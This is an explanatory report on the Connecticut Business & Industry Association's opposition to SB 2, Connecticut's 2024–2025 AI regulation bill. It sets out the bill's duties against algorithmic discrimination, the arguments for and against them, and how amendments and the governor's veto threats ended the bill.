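# The Connecticut Business & Industry Association's opposition to Connecticut's AI bill SB 2

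## What SB 2 would have required, and why its supporters wanted it

Senate Bill 2 (SB 2) was a Connecticut bill to regulate how private companies build and use artificial intelligence (AI) for decisions such as hiring and lending. Senator James Maroney, a Democrat from Milford, sponsored it in 2024 and again, under the same number, in 2025. It passed the state Senate both years but died in the House. Both versions also included training and investment programs and a ban on sharing AI-generated intimate images without consent, but the dispute was mostly about the rules for companies.

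The Connecticut Business & Industry Association (CBIA), the state's main business lobby, objected to those rules and backed the training programs. CBIA traces its roots to 1815 and describes itself as Connecticut's largest business organization. In November 2023 the Hartford Business Journal reported that it had over 4,000 member businesses and had spent $364,931 on lobbying so far that year, the sixth-most of any interest group in the state. Wyatt Bosworth, its assistant counsel, testified on the 2024 bill, and Chris Davis, its vice president for public policy, testified on the 2025 bill. Davis served in the state House from 2011 to 2021, according to his CBIA staff profile, *Chris Davis*.

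### The AI Working Group

SB 2's rules for companies grew out of a law about state government. In June 2023 Governor Ned Lamont signed an act that made state agencies and courts list the AI systems they used. From February 2024 it also barred them from starting a new system without first checking it for unlawful discrimination. The act created a 21-member AI Working Group to advise the legislature on next steps, which could include requirements for private business, according to Puffer's *'Eyes Wide Open'* (2023). Maroney, who co-chaired the group, had fairly light oversight in mind. He said in the Hartford Business Journal's *Connecticut moving toward state regulation of AI use in private industry* that developers and employers would "self-certify" their testing without registering it, and that the attorney general would enforce the rules.

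The group met seven times, heard more than 20 speakers and produced a 255-page report, according to CT Mirror (2024). It recommended AI training for workers, teachers and small businesses, and steps against deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video of real people) in elections and intimate imagery. Its recommendations on private companies were general. It said that some AI should be subject to regulation and that Connecticut should align its rules with global standards such as the European Union's AI Act.

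The task force's recommendations fell well short of a set of duties for companies. CBIA wrote in *Public, Industry Debate Sweeping AI Bill* (2024) that the task force "did not reach consensus" on private-sector regulation. Christopher Gilrein, a task force member from the technology trade association TechNet, told legislators that sections 1–7 of the bill were "far more extensive than what the task force recommended." CBIA and Gilrein both opposed those sections and had reason to stress the gap, but the recommendations that CT Mirror listed do not include a duty of care or impact assessments for companies, both of which were in Maroney's bill.

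### One employer's duties under the bill

Suppose a Hartford employer buys software that scores job applications, and interviews only the people with high scores. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a committee bill that had a hearing that February, would have treated hiring as a "consequential decision", along with decisions in areas such as lending, housing, insurance, education and health care. Because the scores affect who gets an interview, they would be a "substantial factor" in that decision, which would make the software a "high-risk" AI system. The employer would be its "deployer" and the software company its "developer".

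Under an exception in the bill, a score did not count as a substantial factor if a person took part in the data processing behind it, meaningfully considered the data and had the authority to change the result.

From October 1, 2026, the employer would have had to use reasonable care to protect applicants from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The bill defined algorithmic discrimination as any use of AI that results in unlawful differential treatment or impact on a group that state or federal law protects. Because the definition included impact, it could cover software that rejected far more older applicants even if the employer never asked about age.

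The employer would also have needed a risk management policy and a program to carry it out. The policy would have named the principles, processes and staff for finding, recording and reducing the risk of discrimination. It would have been judged against a published framework, such as the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework. The standard would also have depended on the employer's size, so a small firm could have defended a simpler policy than a bank's.

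Then came the impact assessment. The employer, or a contractor, would complete one for the software, repeat it at least once a year, and redo it within 90 days of a substantial modification. As far as the employer could reasonably know these things, it had to cover:

- the software's purpose, intended uses and benefits;
- any foreseeable risks of discrimination, and the steps taken against them;
- the data going in, the outputs coming out, and any data the employer used to customize the system;
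- performance measures and known limitations;
- what the employer disclosed to applicants, and how it monitored the software in use.

The employer would keep these records for at least three years after it last used the software. It would also review the software every year to make sure it was not causing discrimination, and post a statement on its website about the types of high-risk systems it used, how it managed their risks and what information it collected.

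Applicants would get a notice before the software played any part in the decision, with a plain-language description of the system and its purpose. Rejected applicants would be told the main reasons, how much the software had contributed, and the types and sources of data it had processed. They could inspect their personal data and correct mistakes. They could appeal only if the rejection was based on incorrect data, and a person would review the appeal where technically feasible.

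An employer would not need its own policy, assessments, annual review or website statement if the developer agreed by contract to take on those duties and the software kept learning from a broad range of data, not only the employer's own. The employer would have to use the software as intended and make the developer's assessment available to applicants. It would still have to give them the notice, the reasons and the appeal.

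Only the attorney general could enforce these rules. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2025), which covers the version that the committee approved in March 2025, violations would count as unfair trade practices, but the bill gave individuals no right to sue over them. For the first year, the attorney general would have to let companies fix violations before taking action. An employer that had complied with the requirements would also get a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, so a court would assume it had been careful unless the attorney general produced evidence to the contrary. Applicants would keep any claims they had under existing discrimination law.

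### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the previous year's committee version, had the same basic structure but differed on points that both sides cared about.

| | 2024 committee version | 2025 committee bill |
|---|---|---|
| AI's role in the decision | "Controlling factor" | "Substantial factor" |
| Discrimination | "Unjustified" treatment or impact | "Unlawful" treatment or impact |
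| Impact assessment | At deployment and after major changes | Also every year |
| After a rejection | No duty to explain | Reasons, correction, limited appeal |
| Deployer's report to the attorney general | After harm to any consumer | After harm to at least 1,000 consumers |
| Integrators | No separate role | Own duty of reasonable care |

An "integrator" builds someone else's high-risk system into its own product without modifying it, as a payroll company might do with a vendor's scoring tool. Integrators would have needed a contract with the developer dividing up the duties. The 2025 bill also covered general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Developers of these models would have had to document training, testing and data sources, and adopt a copyright policy. The 2024 committee version included similar duties.

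The 2025 text was wider in some places and narrower in others. But the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that took no position on the bill, considered it "significantly more expansive" overall than the version the Senate had passed in 2024, according to the summary of its testimony in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025). The Forum expected the bill to become one of the most extensive AI regulations in the country, and suggested borrowing from Colorado and Virginia to make it more targeted. An amendment removed the duties on developers, integrators and deployers before the Senate passed the 2025 bill, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2025).

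### The case for the bill

"We know that there are biases in our world," CT Mirror quoted Maroney as saying in February 2024, adding that they had also shown up in algorithms. Tanya Hughes, director of the state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, said that AI systems learn from real-world data shaped by past discrimination and can repeat that pattern even if nobody intends them to. Her testimony gave examples from hiring, translation and the deployment of resources. On this view, the remedy is to check results regularly, because an employer that does not look at its results by group may never notice the problem.

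The Connecticut Senate Democrats presented the bill in 2024 as a set of safeguards for a technology they wanted people to use. Maroney summarized the bill as asking companies to look at their systems and make sure they are safe before releasing them. Bob Duff, the majority leader, compared AI with the internet of the 1990s, when a hands-off approach had left consumers exposed to harms such as the loss of privacy. Senator Norm Needleman said that when he called to ask why his credit score was so low, the person on the line told him, "the algorithm is my supervisor."

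Needleman's story conveys the frustration well, but the bill's appeal provisions probably would not have helped him. His low score came from how heavily he used his cards, and he did not say the data were wrong. The 2024 committee version would have given him no appeal, and the 2025 version would have allowed one only over inaccurate data.

Some businesses sided with the supporters. Matthew Wallace, chief executive of the Connecticut software company VRSim, said in 2024 that clear requirements would help his firm grow. In 2025 he added that the bill kept costs down by limiting required testing to bias. Workday, which sells human resources software and would have counted as a developer under the bill, supported the framework and asked for amendments.

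The fullest argument came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington. In EPIC's *Testimony in Support of Connecticut S.B. 2* (2025), the central complaint was secrecy: Connecticut residents had no way to know whether a company had used AI to decide about their job, home or health care, and so no way to challenge the result. EPIC listed wrongful denials of four kinds, each with a press report behind it:

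- housing, where a woman sued after an AI-generated tenant score cost her an apartment;
- medical coverage, where a lawsuit accused UnitedHealth of using faulty AI to deny care to elderly patients;
- jobs, where hiring tools may have been filtering out the best applicants;
- loans, where the report blamed AI bias for denials to Black mortgage applicants.

These examples are good evidence that the risk is real, but weaker evidence of how common the harm is. Two of them rest on lawsuits, and EPIC did not tie any of the four to Connecticut. The UnitedHealth case, as EPIC cited it, was about error rather than discrimination. The bill's duty of reasonable care covered only discrimination, so a system that made mistakes evenly across all groups would have satisfied it. Patients harmed by those mistakes would have had to rely on the rights to reasons, correction and appeal.

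EPIC could cite public demand for those rights. In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,022 American adults in May 2024, 72% said they would be uncomfortable with AI having a role in job interviews, and 91% wanted a way to correct wrong information that an AI system had used about them.

### Critics who found the bill too weak

EPIC supported the bill but wanted it tightened. Other civil rights and consumer groups would support it only if it was tightened. The committee's report lists the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Connecticut as supporting the 2025 bill only if amended, although the group told its own readers that it supported the bill and wanted stronger language. The NAACP's state conference opposed the bill unless legislators closed its loopholes.

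Their main worry was that companies could decide for themselves that the rules did not apply. In its *Testimony of the Center for Democracy & Technology on Senate Bill 2* (2024), CDT explained that vendors almost always describe their software as an aid to human judgment, and employers always say that a person has the final word. Under the 2024 "controlling factor" test, an employer could have a manager approve every score without reading it and declare itself exempt. It would then not have to disclose the software, so applicants and regulators would have nothing to contest.

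New York City's experience suggests that the difficulty CDT described arises in practice. The city requires employers that use AI in hiring to publish bias audits, but only where the AI substantially assists or replaces human discretion. When researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports checked 391 employers, fewer than 20 had posted the required audits or notices. The researchers partly attributed this to definitions that let companies decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Outsiders cannot easily tell which of the other employers broke the law and which were never subject to it.

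The 2025 bill addressed some of CDT's concerns with the looser "substantial factor" test and the new duty to explain a rejection. EPIC thought the test was still too narrow because software had to alter the outcome, not merely assist in reaching it. It also objected to an exemption for "narrow procedural" tasks, which it feared a company might stretch to cover résumé screening. The committee narrowed that exemption in the version it approved in March, so that it no longer protected software that was a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

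Consumer Reports wanted to remove what it called overbroad exemptions for entire industries. The approved version, for instance, deemed certain banks and insurers in compliance. Consumer Reports also wanted to delete the clause that let a company refuse an appeal if it judged that one was not in the consumer's best interest.

Other objections concerned what the duties would achieve. The ACLU argued that the bill required a company to complete an impact assessment but not to fix any discrimination it found. This is partly right. CDT had asked in 2024 for a ban on continuing to use a system after a bad assessment, and the bill did not include one. But the risk management policy had to include steps to mitigate the risks, and an employer that found a serious problem and ignored it would have had trouble claiming that it had used reasonable care.

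EPIC's objection to the standard itself is harder to answer. Ordinary civil rights law forbids discrimination outright, but the bill required companies only to take care to avoid it, and presumed they had done so if they met what EPIC called "largely documentation obligations". EPIC feared that courts might apply this weaker standard in existing discrimination cases.

EPIC and Consumer Reports also asked for a private right of action. EPIC argued that state attorneys general are often short of staff and money, and that companies that know this may risk breaking the law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, praised the bill for leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone.

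## CBIA's arguments and the replies to them

At both public hearings on SB 2, CBIA objected to the private-sector rules (sections 1–7 of the 2024 bill and sections 1–10 of the 2025 bill) but supported other parts. On February 29, 2024, it backed AI training in the state's workforce programs, an online "AI Academy", community-college certificates and shared high-performance computing. On February 26, 2025, it supported eight sections, according to CBIA's *Lawmakers Review Sweeping AI Bill* (2025). These included the academy, a computing cluster, a ban on sharing synthetic intimate images and a "regulatory sandbox", a state program in which companies can develop and test new AI systems.

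In 2025, Chris Davis asked the committee to consider exempting small businesses from "all of the regulatory requirements" in those ten sections, according to *Business, industry groups raise concerns about CT's efforts to regulate artificial intelligence* (Krechevsky, 2025). The Connecticut General Assembly's report on the hearing therefore lists CBIA as commenting and "requesting exemption". It lists the Connecticut Hospital Association, the Yankee Institute and others as opponents.

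That label slightly understates CBIA's opposition. Davis also warned that sections 1–10 would discourage investment in general, which a small-business exemption would not have fixed. Still, CBIA used milder language about SB 2 than about SB 1484, a separate bill on AI in the workplace that let employees sue. In April 2025 it wrote that it "continues to oppose" SB 1484, but it wrote that it had "concerns" about SB 2.

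### Compliance costs for small firms

Davis mainly argued that complying with the bill would take money and time. In testimony quoted by the Hartford Business Journal, he said that impact assessments, risk management programs and records of AI decisions would "impose substantial costs on small businesses". He argued that many firms might give up useful software rather than comply. CBIA added, correctly, that the 2025 bill required the assessments every year even if the software had not changed. It was also right that the promised help was uncertain. Its *Lawmakers Advance AI Regulatory Bills* (2025) pointed out that the version the committee approved in March told the attorney general to assist small businesses only if existing budgets allowed.

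CBIA illustrated the burden with examples from hiring, and the wording of the bills makes it possible to check them.

### The exemption for firms with under 50 employees

The version the Senate passed in April 2024 exempted some small deployers. According to the clause quoted in CBIA's *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* (2024), an employer qualified if it had fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees and did not use its own data to train the system. The bill did not define training, and CBIA argued that hiring software would need fine-tuning with the employer's own data, so the exemption presumably would not apply.

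Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. A small firm whose vendor adjusted the software using records of its past hires would probably have lost the exemption. But CBIA's example was an employer that buys software "off-the-shelf" and uses it "without modification", which is hard to reconcile with software that has to be fine-tuned. Running résumés through a finished product is not training in the ordinary sense. The uncertain cases are products that keep learning from each customer's choices, such as which candidates a manager interviews, and a small employer might not know whether its data were training such a system. CBIA had found a real gap in the drafting, which a one-sentence definition could have closed.

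The Connecticut General Assembly's committee bill of February 2025 based its exception for deployers on a contract with the developer instead of headcount. The exception excluded only employers that trained the system exclusively on their own data, so some fine-tuning on a firm's records would no longer have disqualified the firm.

The new terms created another problem for small firms by requiring the developer's agreement. Workday told the committee that putting all the responsibility on developers was ineffective and conflicted with existing law. A ten-person firm would have had little leverage over a supplier that took this view. The exception also would not have covered a tool that stopped learning after purchase.

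### Job boards, résumés and interview scheduling

In 2025 CBIA claimed that a small employer's standard hiring process could trigger impact assessments "at virtually every stage". The February bill required assessments only for high-risk systems. In hiring, these were tools that made the decision or altered its outcome, and the bill exempted tools intended for a "narrow procedural task". This test gives different results for different CBIA examples.

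| CBIA's example | Assessment needed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Screening software that evaluates candidates | Yes | Its output helps decide who gets the job |
| Filters that show only qualified candidates | Yes | The employer never considers the others |
| Writing-sample analysis | Yes, if the employer relies on it | A rating is a judgment about a person |
| Salary tools | Sometimes | Setting one person's pay counts; a general range for a post probably does not |
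| Résumé parsing | Usually not | Copying details into fields is a narrow task; scoring them is not |
| Job boards and social media | Usually not | Posting a vacancy decides nothing about an applicant; ranking applicants may |
| Interview scheduling and status messages | No | Neither affects who gets the job |

Job boards are the most arguable case. If a platform shows an advertisement mostly to young men, other people may never learn of the vacancy. But the bill was about decisions, and the employer has not used the platform to make a decision about those people.

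CBIA also counted a separate assessment for each platform's algorithm. But the bill allowed a single assessment to cover a comparable set of systems, so an employer with three similar screening tools could have written one assessment for all three. The employer could also have used a single risk management policy for all its high-risk systems.

CBIA was therefore right about the software at the center of the hiring process and mostly wrong about the routine tools around it. Its argument that the two are hard to tell apart was stronger. Workday thought the definition of "substantial factor" would cover some low-risk tools, while EPIC found it too narrow. If specialists could read the definitions so differently, a small employer might well have needed a lawyer. The revised bill helped a little by giving examples of narrow tasks, such as sorting incoming documents and detecting duplicate applications.

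### Human review of rejections

In 2025, CBIA objected to "mandatory human reviews of adverse decisions that businesses cannot appeal". It still objected after the Senate cut most of the private-sector rules, warning in *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025) that businesses would have to meet "any consumer that disagrees with a decision".

The committee bill required much less than that. It allowed appeals only over inaccurate data, and the clause did not mention a meeting or set up an outside reviewer. The employer would have provided the appeal, so it is unclear what ruling a business would have wanted to challenge. CBIA's description of the Senate-passed version also tied appeals to incorrect data.

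Employers would still have had to look into claims of error, including unfounded ones. But giving reasons would probably have taken more work than handling appeals. An employer that used software to reject 400 applicants would have had to give all 400 a statement of reasons, but would have had to offer an appeal only to those rejected because of wrong data.

### How much compliance would have cost

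CBIA put no dollar figure on these burdens in its articles about the hearings and votes. In the estimate most relevant to its case, Brianna January, a witness for Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill, estimated compliance costs in Connecticut at about $224 million.

The Connecticut General Assembly's report gives the $224 million total but not the calculation, the number of companies or the period covered. The average would be $11,200 per firm if the total covered 20,000 firms, but $224,000 if it covered 1,000. The statewide total also does not show whether small employers or large developers would have paid most of it. It is an opponent's estimate that the costs would be high, and it cannot support CBIA's narrower claim that small firms could not afford them.

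In 2024 CBIA's Wyatt Bosworth told the Hartford Business Journal that 20% of recently surveyed members were using AI in some form and that 35% expected to use it within five years. The newspaper did not give the number of respondents or the response rate. CBIA wrote that it and the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering had surveyed over 2,000 small businesses about AI, but it did not say whether the percentages came from that survey or give a response rate. If firms interested in AI were more likely to answer, the figures would be too high.

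A bigger limitation is that using AI "in some form" includes drafting emails and advertisements, which the high-risk rules did not cover. The survey therefore gives little idea of how many firms would have needed an impact assessment. Estimates of AI use also vary widely. CBIA's *2025 Survey of Connecticut Businesses* (2025) found that 36% of firms used AI. CBIA's *Connecticut Small Businesses Among Leading AI Adopters* (2025) cites a U.S. Chamber of Commerce estimate that 72% of Connecticut small businesses used it that year.

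Hartford Business Journal's *CT experts see cautious, uneven progress as companies confront AI's growing pains* reports that 73% of non-users in CBIA's 2025 survey were unsure how to incorporate AI, 20% had privacy concerns and 7% had liability concerns. These answers support CBIA's case for training more than its warnings about regulation. They don't directly test those warnings, because SB 2 had not become law and liability concerns might have grown if it had. In an April 2024 letter to the speaker of the Connecticut House, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote that a significant number of small companies were already avoiding AI over "legal or compliance issues".

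Some small firms thought the costs were manageable. Matthew Wallace testified that VRSim already included AI testing in its development costs. But unlike a software company, a restaurant or machine shop that buys a hiring tool may have nobody on staff who can test it.

Rock Vitale, who founded the small AI company soEasie, called the bill "sensible" and named impact assessments among its most important features, but he asked the committee to consider exempting small businesses because they lack the resources of large corporations. His request supports Davis's better than the matching one in the Connecticut River Valley Chamber of Commerce's *Senate Bill 2, An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The chamber speaks for more than 550 members, but parts of its testimony match CBIA's almost word for word.

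Workday described the bill's accountability tools as "practical and familiar", and the Business Software Alliance supported risk management programs and impact assessments. Their support is good evidence that large software companies could do this work, but weaker evidence that their smaller customers could.

On balance, CBIA had a reasonable case for lighter duties on small employers that only buy AI software, but Davis asked for small businesses to be exempt from all ten sections. Their applicants would then have received no notice and no reasons for a rejection, even though a firm can tell people that it uses scoring software without employing a data scientist. The exemption would also have covered small developers, who are best placed to test their own products.

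### Existing discrimination law and sector rules

CBIA also argued that much of the protection was already in place. In 2024 Bosworth said that insurance, financial services and health care already followed strict rules on data protection, consumer rights and the ethical use of AI. The Connecticut Insurance Department had issued guidance on insurers' use of AI that February. In 2025 CBIA supported Governor Lamont's AI bill, SB 1249, which clarified that using AI does not excuse discrimination under existing law. CBIA said this clarification would not burden employers excessively.

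CBIA was largely right that discrimination was already illegal. The 2025 bill covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, so it relied on existing bans. The Connecticut Council on Freedom of Information called this definition too narrow and preferred the 2024 wording.

But a ban on discrimination doesn't end the secrecy that EPIC complained about, and the bill's new duties dealt with that secrecy. The Connecticut Trial Lawyers Association supported the bill largely because it made companies accountable for AI decisions. The association also praised a clause that preserved existing claims, noting that a borrower could still sue under credit discrimination law if an AI lending system discriminated by gender.

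Bosworth's point about regulated industries was a good reason to avoid duplicate paperwork, and the 2025 bill partly did so. An assessment written for another law counted under SB 2 if it was reasonably similar to the one SB 2 required. Besides its provision for certain banks and insurers, the bill exempted organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, in some circumstances, though hospitals still wanted a full exemption for health care. But rules for insurers do not protect someone applying for an apartment or a job at a shop, so they were no reason to drop SB 2's rules for other companies.

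### Investment and the "patchwork"

Bosworth told legislators in 2024 that the bill "could chill AI innovation in our state". That April, CBIA argued that because Connecticut would be the first state to regulate private AI systems, companies, especially AI start-ups, might leave or stay away if other Northeastern states had no similar rules. It also relayed a proposal from businesses and economic development leaders to delay the rules until a critical mass of surrounding states had adopted similar ones. By 2025 CBIA was warning of a "patchwork" of state regulations, a concern the Lamont administration shared.

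The text of the 2025 committee bill weakens the claim about relocation. Its duties applied to companies doing business in Connecticut and protected Connecticut residents. An AI start-up that moved from Hartford to Springfield, Massachusetts, but kept selling hiring software to Connecticut employers would generally have had the same duties as before. More plausibly, vendors would have raised their prices in Connecticut or stopped selling there, or local employers would have avoided the software. Some founders might also have avoided a state they saw as hostile to AI, but CBIA's articles on the bill name no company that did.

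Technology companies disagreed about the bill. Connecticut Public (2024) reported that Microsoft and IBM favored it and that Google, according to Maroney, had moved from opposed to neutral. The Consumer Technology Association, whose more than 1,000 members are mostly small or mid-sized companies, opposed the bill. This division is easier to explain by the cost of compliance, which large companies can more easily afford, than by a general threat to innovation. David Zboray, VRSim's operations manager, thought clear rules would help smaller firms compete. He testified that without them the sector would be "ceded entirely to a handful of tech giants".

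The patchwork argument is stronger, because companies that operate in several states have to compare definitions and may have to prepare separate documents for each state. SB 2 would have reduced this work by accepting similar assessments and referring to national and international risk frameworks, but businesses would still have had to check whether their existing documents were enough.

CBIA also exaggerated how isolated Connecticut was. It wrote in April 2024 that no other Northeastern state had proposed similar legislation. Maroney told the Hartford Business Journal that year that Vermont and Virginia had similar bills, and that Connecticut officials had talked with legislators from at least 30 states.

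It is also hard to see what state law would have satisfied CBIA on this point. After the Senate removed many of the bill's duties in May 2025, CBIA still had concerns about the effect of "any substantive regulation of AI use" on investment. That objection applies to a rule no matter how little it costs to follow. CBIA supported it with predictions, but Colorado offers a better test because it passed a law of this kind.

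### The lack of consensus

In 2024 Bosworth stressed that sections 1–7 were not "consensus items" of the AI Working Group. He told the Hartford Business Journal that it was "really critical" for business to have buy-in and help develop any rules. The group had not agreed on these sections, but that was a weak reason to reject them. Its members included industry representatives such as TechNet's Christopher Gilrein, so requiring consensus would have let the companies facing regulation block the rules.

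Businesses took part in shaping the bill. Vitale joined strategy sessions with Maroney and his team in 2024, the same year CBIA offered to work with the committee on a regulatory framework. In March 2025, the committee revised its definitions after hearing from companies and other groups. At the 2025 hearing, Workday and the Business Software Alliance suggested changes to particular definitions and duties, while Davis asked for small businesses to be exempt from the rules entirely. By then CBIA no longer listed the lack of consensus among its key concerns, and it listed the cost to small businesses first.

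## How far CBIA's arguments changed the bill

Maroney rewrote SB 2 several times to win over critics, and some of his changes matched what CBIA wanted. The first major change, in April 2024, concerned who would enforce the rules.

### The 2024 amendments

The original 2024 bill left enforcement to the attorney general. In March the General Law Committee, which Maroney co-chairs, added the Department of Consumer Protection and the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities as enforcers. According to CBIA's *Committee Approves Amended Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2024), the amended bill would have made failing to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination a discriminatory practice. The commission could have investigated such failures and brought an enforcement action if the company did not fix the problem within 60 days.

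Individuals could also have complained to the commission. CBIA's *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024) called this "a back-door private right of action". That was a slight exaggeration, because people would have gone to a state agency rather than straight to court. But a rejected job applicant could have started a case without waiting for the attorney general to act.

The Senate removed both agencies on April 17. CBIA called this a "major positive change" but did not say it had asked for it. CBIA had testified in February, before the committee added the commission, and its March article described the new powers without calling for their removal. Maroney also had a more pressing reason to narrow the bill. Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* reports that House Speaker Matt Ritter, a Democrat from Hartford, warned him that same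 week that a House vote was unlikely unless he addressed the Lamont administration's concerns about the first seven sections.

The other changes on April 17 narrowed some requirements and expanded another. The amendment would have required companies to report discrimination to the attorney general only once they found that it had happened, and no longer when it was reasonably likely. It would also have limited the public disclosure rule to high-risk systems. But it would have let people appeal any adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. The appeal CBIA opposed in 2025 was narrower, covering only decisions based on incorrect data.

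The bill changed again before the final Senate vote. In mid-April CBIA still described a high-risk system as one that was a "controlling factor" in a decision. The Senate-passed text, as quoted in CBIA's *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024), used the looser "substantial factor", which would have covered more software. Small employers got the exemption for firms with fewer than 50 employees, which CBIA thought few could use. CBIA's side had gained on enforcement and reporting, but sections 1–7, the part it objected to, remained in the bill. The Senate passed it 24–12 on April 24, with every Republican opposed.

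### The first veto threat

Ritter did not want to hold the vote without the governor's agreement. Connecticut Public quoted him as saying of Maroney, "We're stuck between him and the governor." But after the Senate acted, Ritter indicated that he might call a vote unless the administration said outright that it would veto the bill.

*Connecticut swings big on AI regulation* (Lazzaro, 2024) quotes Governor Lamont objecting to "50 states each doing their own thing". He did not want Connecticut to go first and preferred to work with other governors. He also feared that heavy rules would send AI start-ups to Georgia or Texas. The session ended on May 8 without a House vote.

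### How the 2025 bill shrank

The committee clarified several definitions in the 2025 bill but did not give small businesses the exemption that Chris Davis had requested in February. It approved the bill 17–4 on March 21. Maroney made the major cuts in two steps on May 14, the day of the Senate vote.

That morning he announced a version that replaced the discrimination mandates with an incentive. Companies that followed a recognized framework for responsible AI would have been protected from punitive damages, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*. This was still too contentious, and by the evening he had dropped the discrimination sections. Four Republicans co-sponsored the final amendment, which passed 32–4 with votes from all 25 Democrats and seven of the 11 Republicans, CT Mirror reported.

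The amendment removed the impact assessments, the risk management programs and the duty of reasonable care. It also removed the separate rules for integrators, a role CBIA had called unclear. Companies would still have had to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, give notice before a consequential decision, explain rejections and offer the limited appeal.

Davis had sought relief for small firms on CBIA's behalf. The Senate went further and lifted the most expensive duties from firms of every size, but it gave small businesses no exemption from the remaining duties. CBIA complained that the Senate had removed every exemption except the one for organizations covered by HIPAA, though the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research also lists one for federal contractors. The amendment also added a provision that would have required employers to state in notices of plant closings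 and mass layoffs whether AI or other technology was a reason.

CBIA wrote that these cuts followed "pushback from numerous industries", while Maroney told Pluribus News that he had put a strong bipartisan vote first, hoping it would help the bill in the House. He blamed himself for not building a bigger coalition. Both accounts can be true, because Republican senators were making many of the same arguments as business groups. Paul Cicarella, the committee's senior Republican senator, said he wanted companies to know that Connecticut would not "put burdens on them".

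The day after the vote, Lamont called the changes "constructive" and said he would look at the bill. But he later threatened a veto, and the House let the bill die when the session ended on June 4. CT Mirror reported that he feared damage to the state's technology sector, but did not report which of the remaining sections worried him.

Although SB 2 failed, SB 1295, a privacy act enacted that year, gave companies some similar duties. Consumers gained the right to question certain automated decisions and, for housing decisions, to have wrong information corrected before the company reconsidered.

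### Who stopped the bill

CBIA's account of the bill's failure in 2024 agrees with nearly all the others. CBIA wrote that the decision not to hold a vote came shortly after Lamont's veto threat, and it listed industry among several groups with concerns. The Associated Press reported more bluntly in Newsday (2024) that the threat "scuttled" the bill. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bill Targeting Private Sector Stalls in Connecticut House* (2024) attributed the failure to a standoff between Ritter and Lamont. Ritter's remark at the end of the session that some bills fail "because of time" was about legislation in general.

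CBIA gave business a larger role in the bill's 2025 failure than Maroney's office did. CBIA's *AI Regulatory Measure Fails* (2025) attributes the outcome to "strong opposition from the business community and the Lamont administration". Maroney's office mentioned only the governor, saying in the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Senate Rejection of Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2025) that the bill failed "due to a veto threat".

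Ritter's statements are the best evidence, because he decided which bills the House voted on. As the Senate prepared to vote in May 2025, he said that if Maroney had reached a deal with the administration, "We'd love to run the bill" (Craven, 2025, *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*). In both years he made the bill's chances depend on the governor. Business opposition may well have mattered, but if so, it was probably mostly through its influence on Lamont.

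### Lamont, O'Keefe and SB 1249

The administration's case against the bill came largely from Daniel O'Keefe, the commissioner of economic and community development and Lamont's chief innovation officer. Government Technology reported that he opposed it in both sessions. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's summary of his 2025 testimony, he told the committee that sections 1–10 were complex, that regulating AI early was risky and that companies might leave the state instead of complying. He considered the discrimination provisions unnecessary because the state could strengthen its existing rules. He wanted a regional approach if the federal government did not act.

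O'Keefe also thought that a state with 1% of the country's population should not be among the first to regulate. He told CT Mirror that SB 2 would send the message, "Because we don't understand this yet, you can't innovate here." This overstated the bill's restrictions, since companies could use high-risk AI if they took precautions.

Lamont's alternative, SB 1249, proposed an investment fund, a regulatory sandbox, some disclosure requirements and a clause stating that existing discrimination law applied to AI. The General Law Committee approved it along with SB 2, but CT Mirror did not list it among the AI measures that became law that year.

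CBIA supported SB 1249, and its arguments against SB 2 closely resembled O'Keefe's. Both warned about a patchwork of state laws, lost investment and duplication of existing law. But neither CBIA's articles nor the press coverage of the two failures describes a meeting, letter or other contact in which CBIA persuaded Lamont or O'Keefe to oppose the bill. CBIA's 2023 lobbying spending covered all its issues and predated SB 2.

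Where one side visibly drew on the other, CBIA was quoting the administration. Its March 2025 article quoted O'Keefe on the need for common regional rules, and its April article devoted a section to his testimony. After the bill died, CBIA wrote that the business community had "joined the administration" in its concerns. Lamont, a former businessman, could have reached these views without CBIA's help.

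The May 2025 amendment also looks more like a response to O'Keefe than to Davis. O'Keefe objected to the company rules themselves, and Maroney removed most of them without creating a small-business exemption.

### The other lobbies

CBIA was one of many groups pressing legislators, and some of the others had requests that are easier to match with results.

In 2024 TechNet asked the legislature to hold sections 1–7 until the next session, which is in effect what happened. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to Ritter shortly after the Senate vote that April to urge more time for review. The Consumer Technology Association, based in Virginia, sent legislators a three-page letter warning of compliance duties that would reach "far beyond Connecticut". In the most direct press statement that lobbying worked in 2024, Lazzaro wrote that strong industry opposition had "seemingly" affected the bill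 and its support, and gave this letter, not CBIA's lobbying, as the example.

Hospitals have the clearest claim to a specific change. The Connecticut Hospital Association's *SB 2, An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposed the bill and asked legislators to exempt health care if they went ahead. Three hospital organizations sent nearly identical testimony, and Yale New Haven Health and Hartford HealthCare made similar requests. The May amendment exempted health care providers and health plans from the disclosure rules and dropped health care from the list of consequential decisions. It also dropped insurance, whose trade groups had stressed how heavily the state already regulated the industry.

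The hospitals asked for a specific exemption and got it, though the timing does not prove that their request caused it. CBIA did not get its main request that year. Its general warnings about cost and investment may have helped create doubts about the bill, but TechNet, Chamber of Progress, the Yankee Institute and others were giving the same warnings, and the available evidence is not enough to separate CBIA's effect from theirs.

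### What was left in SB 5

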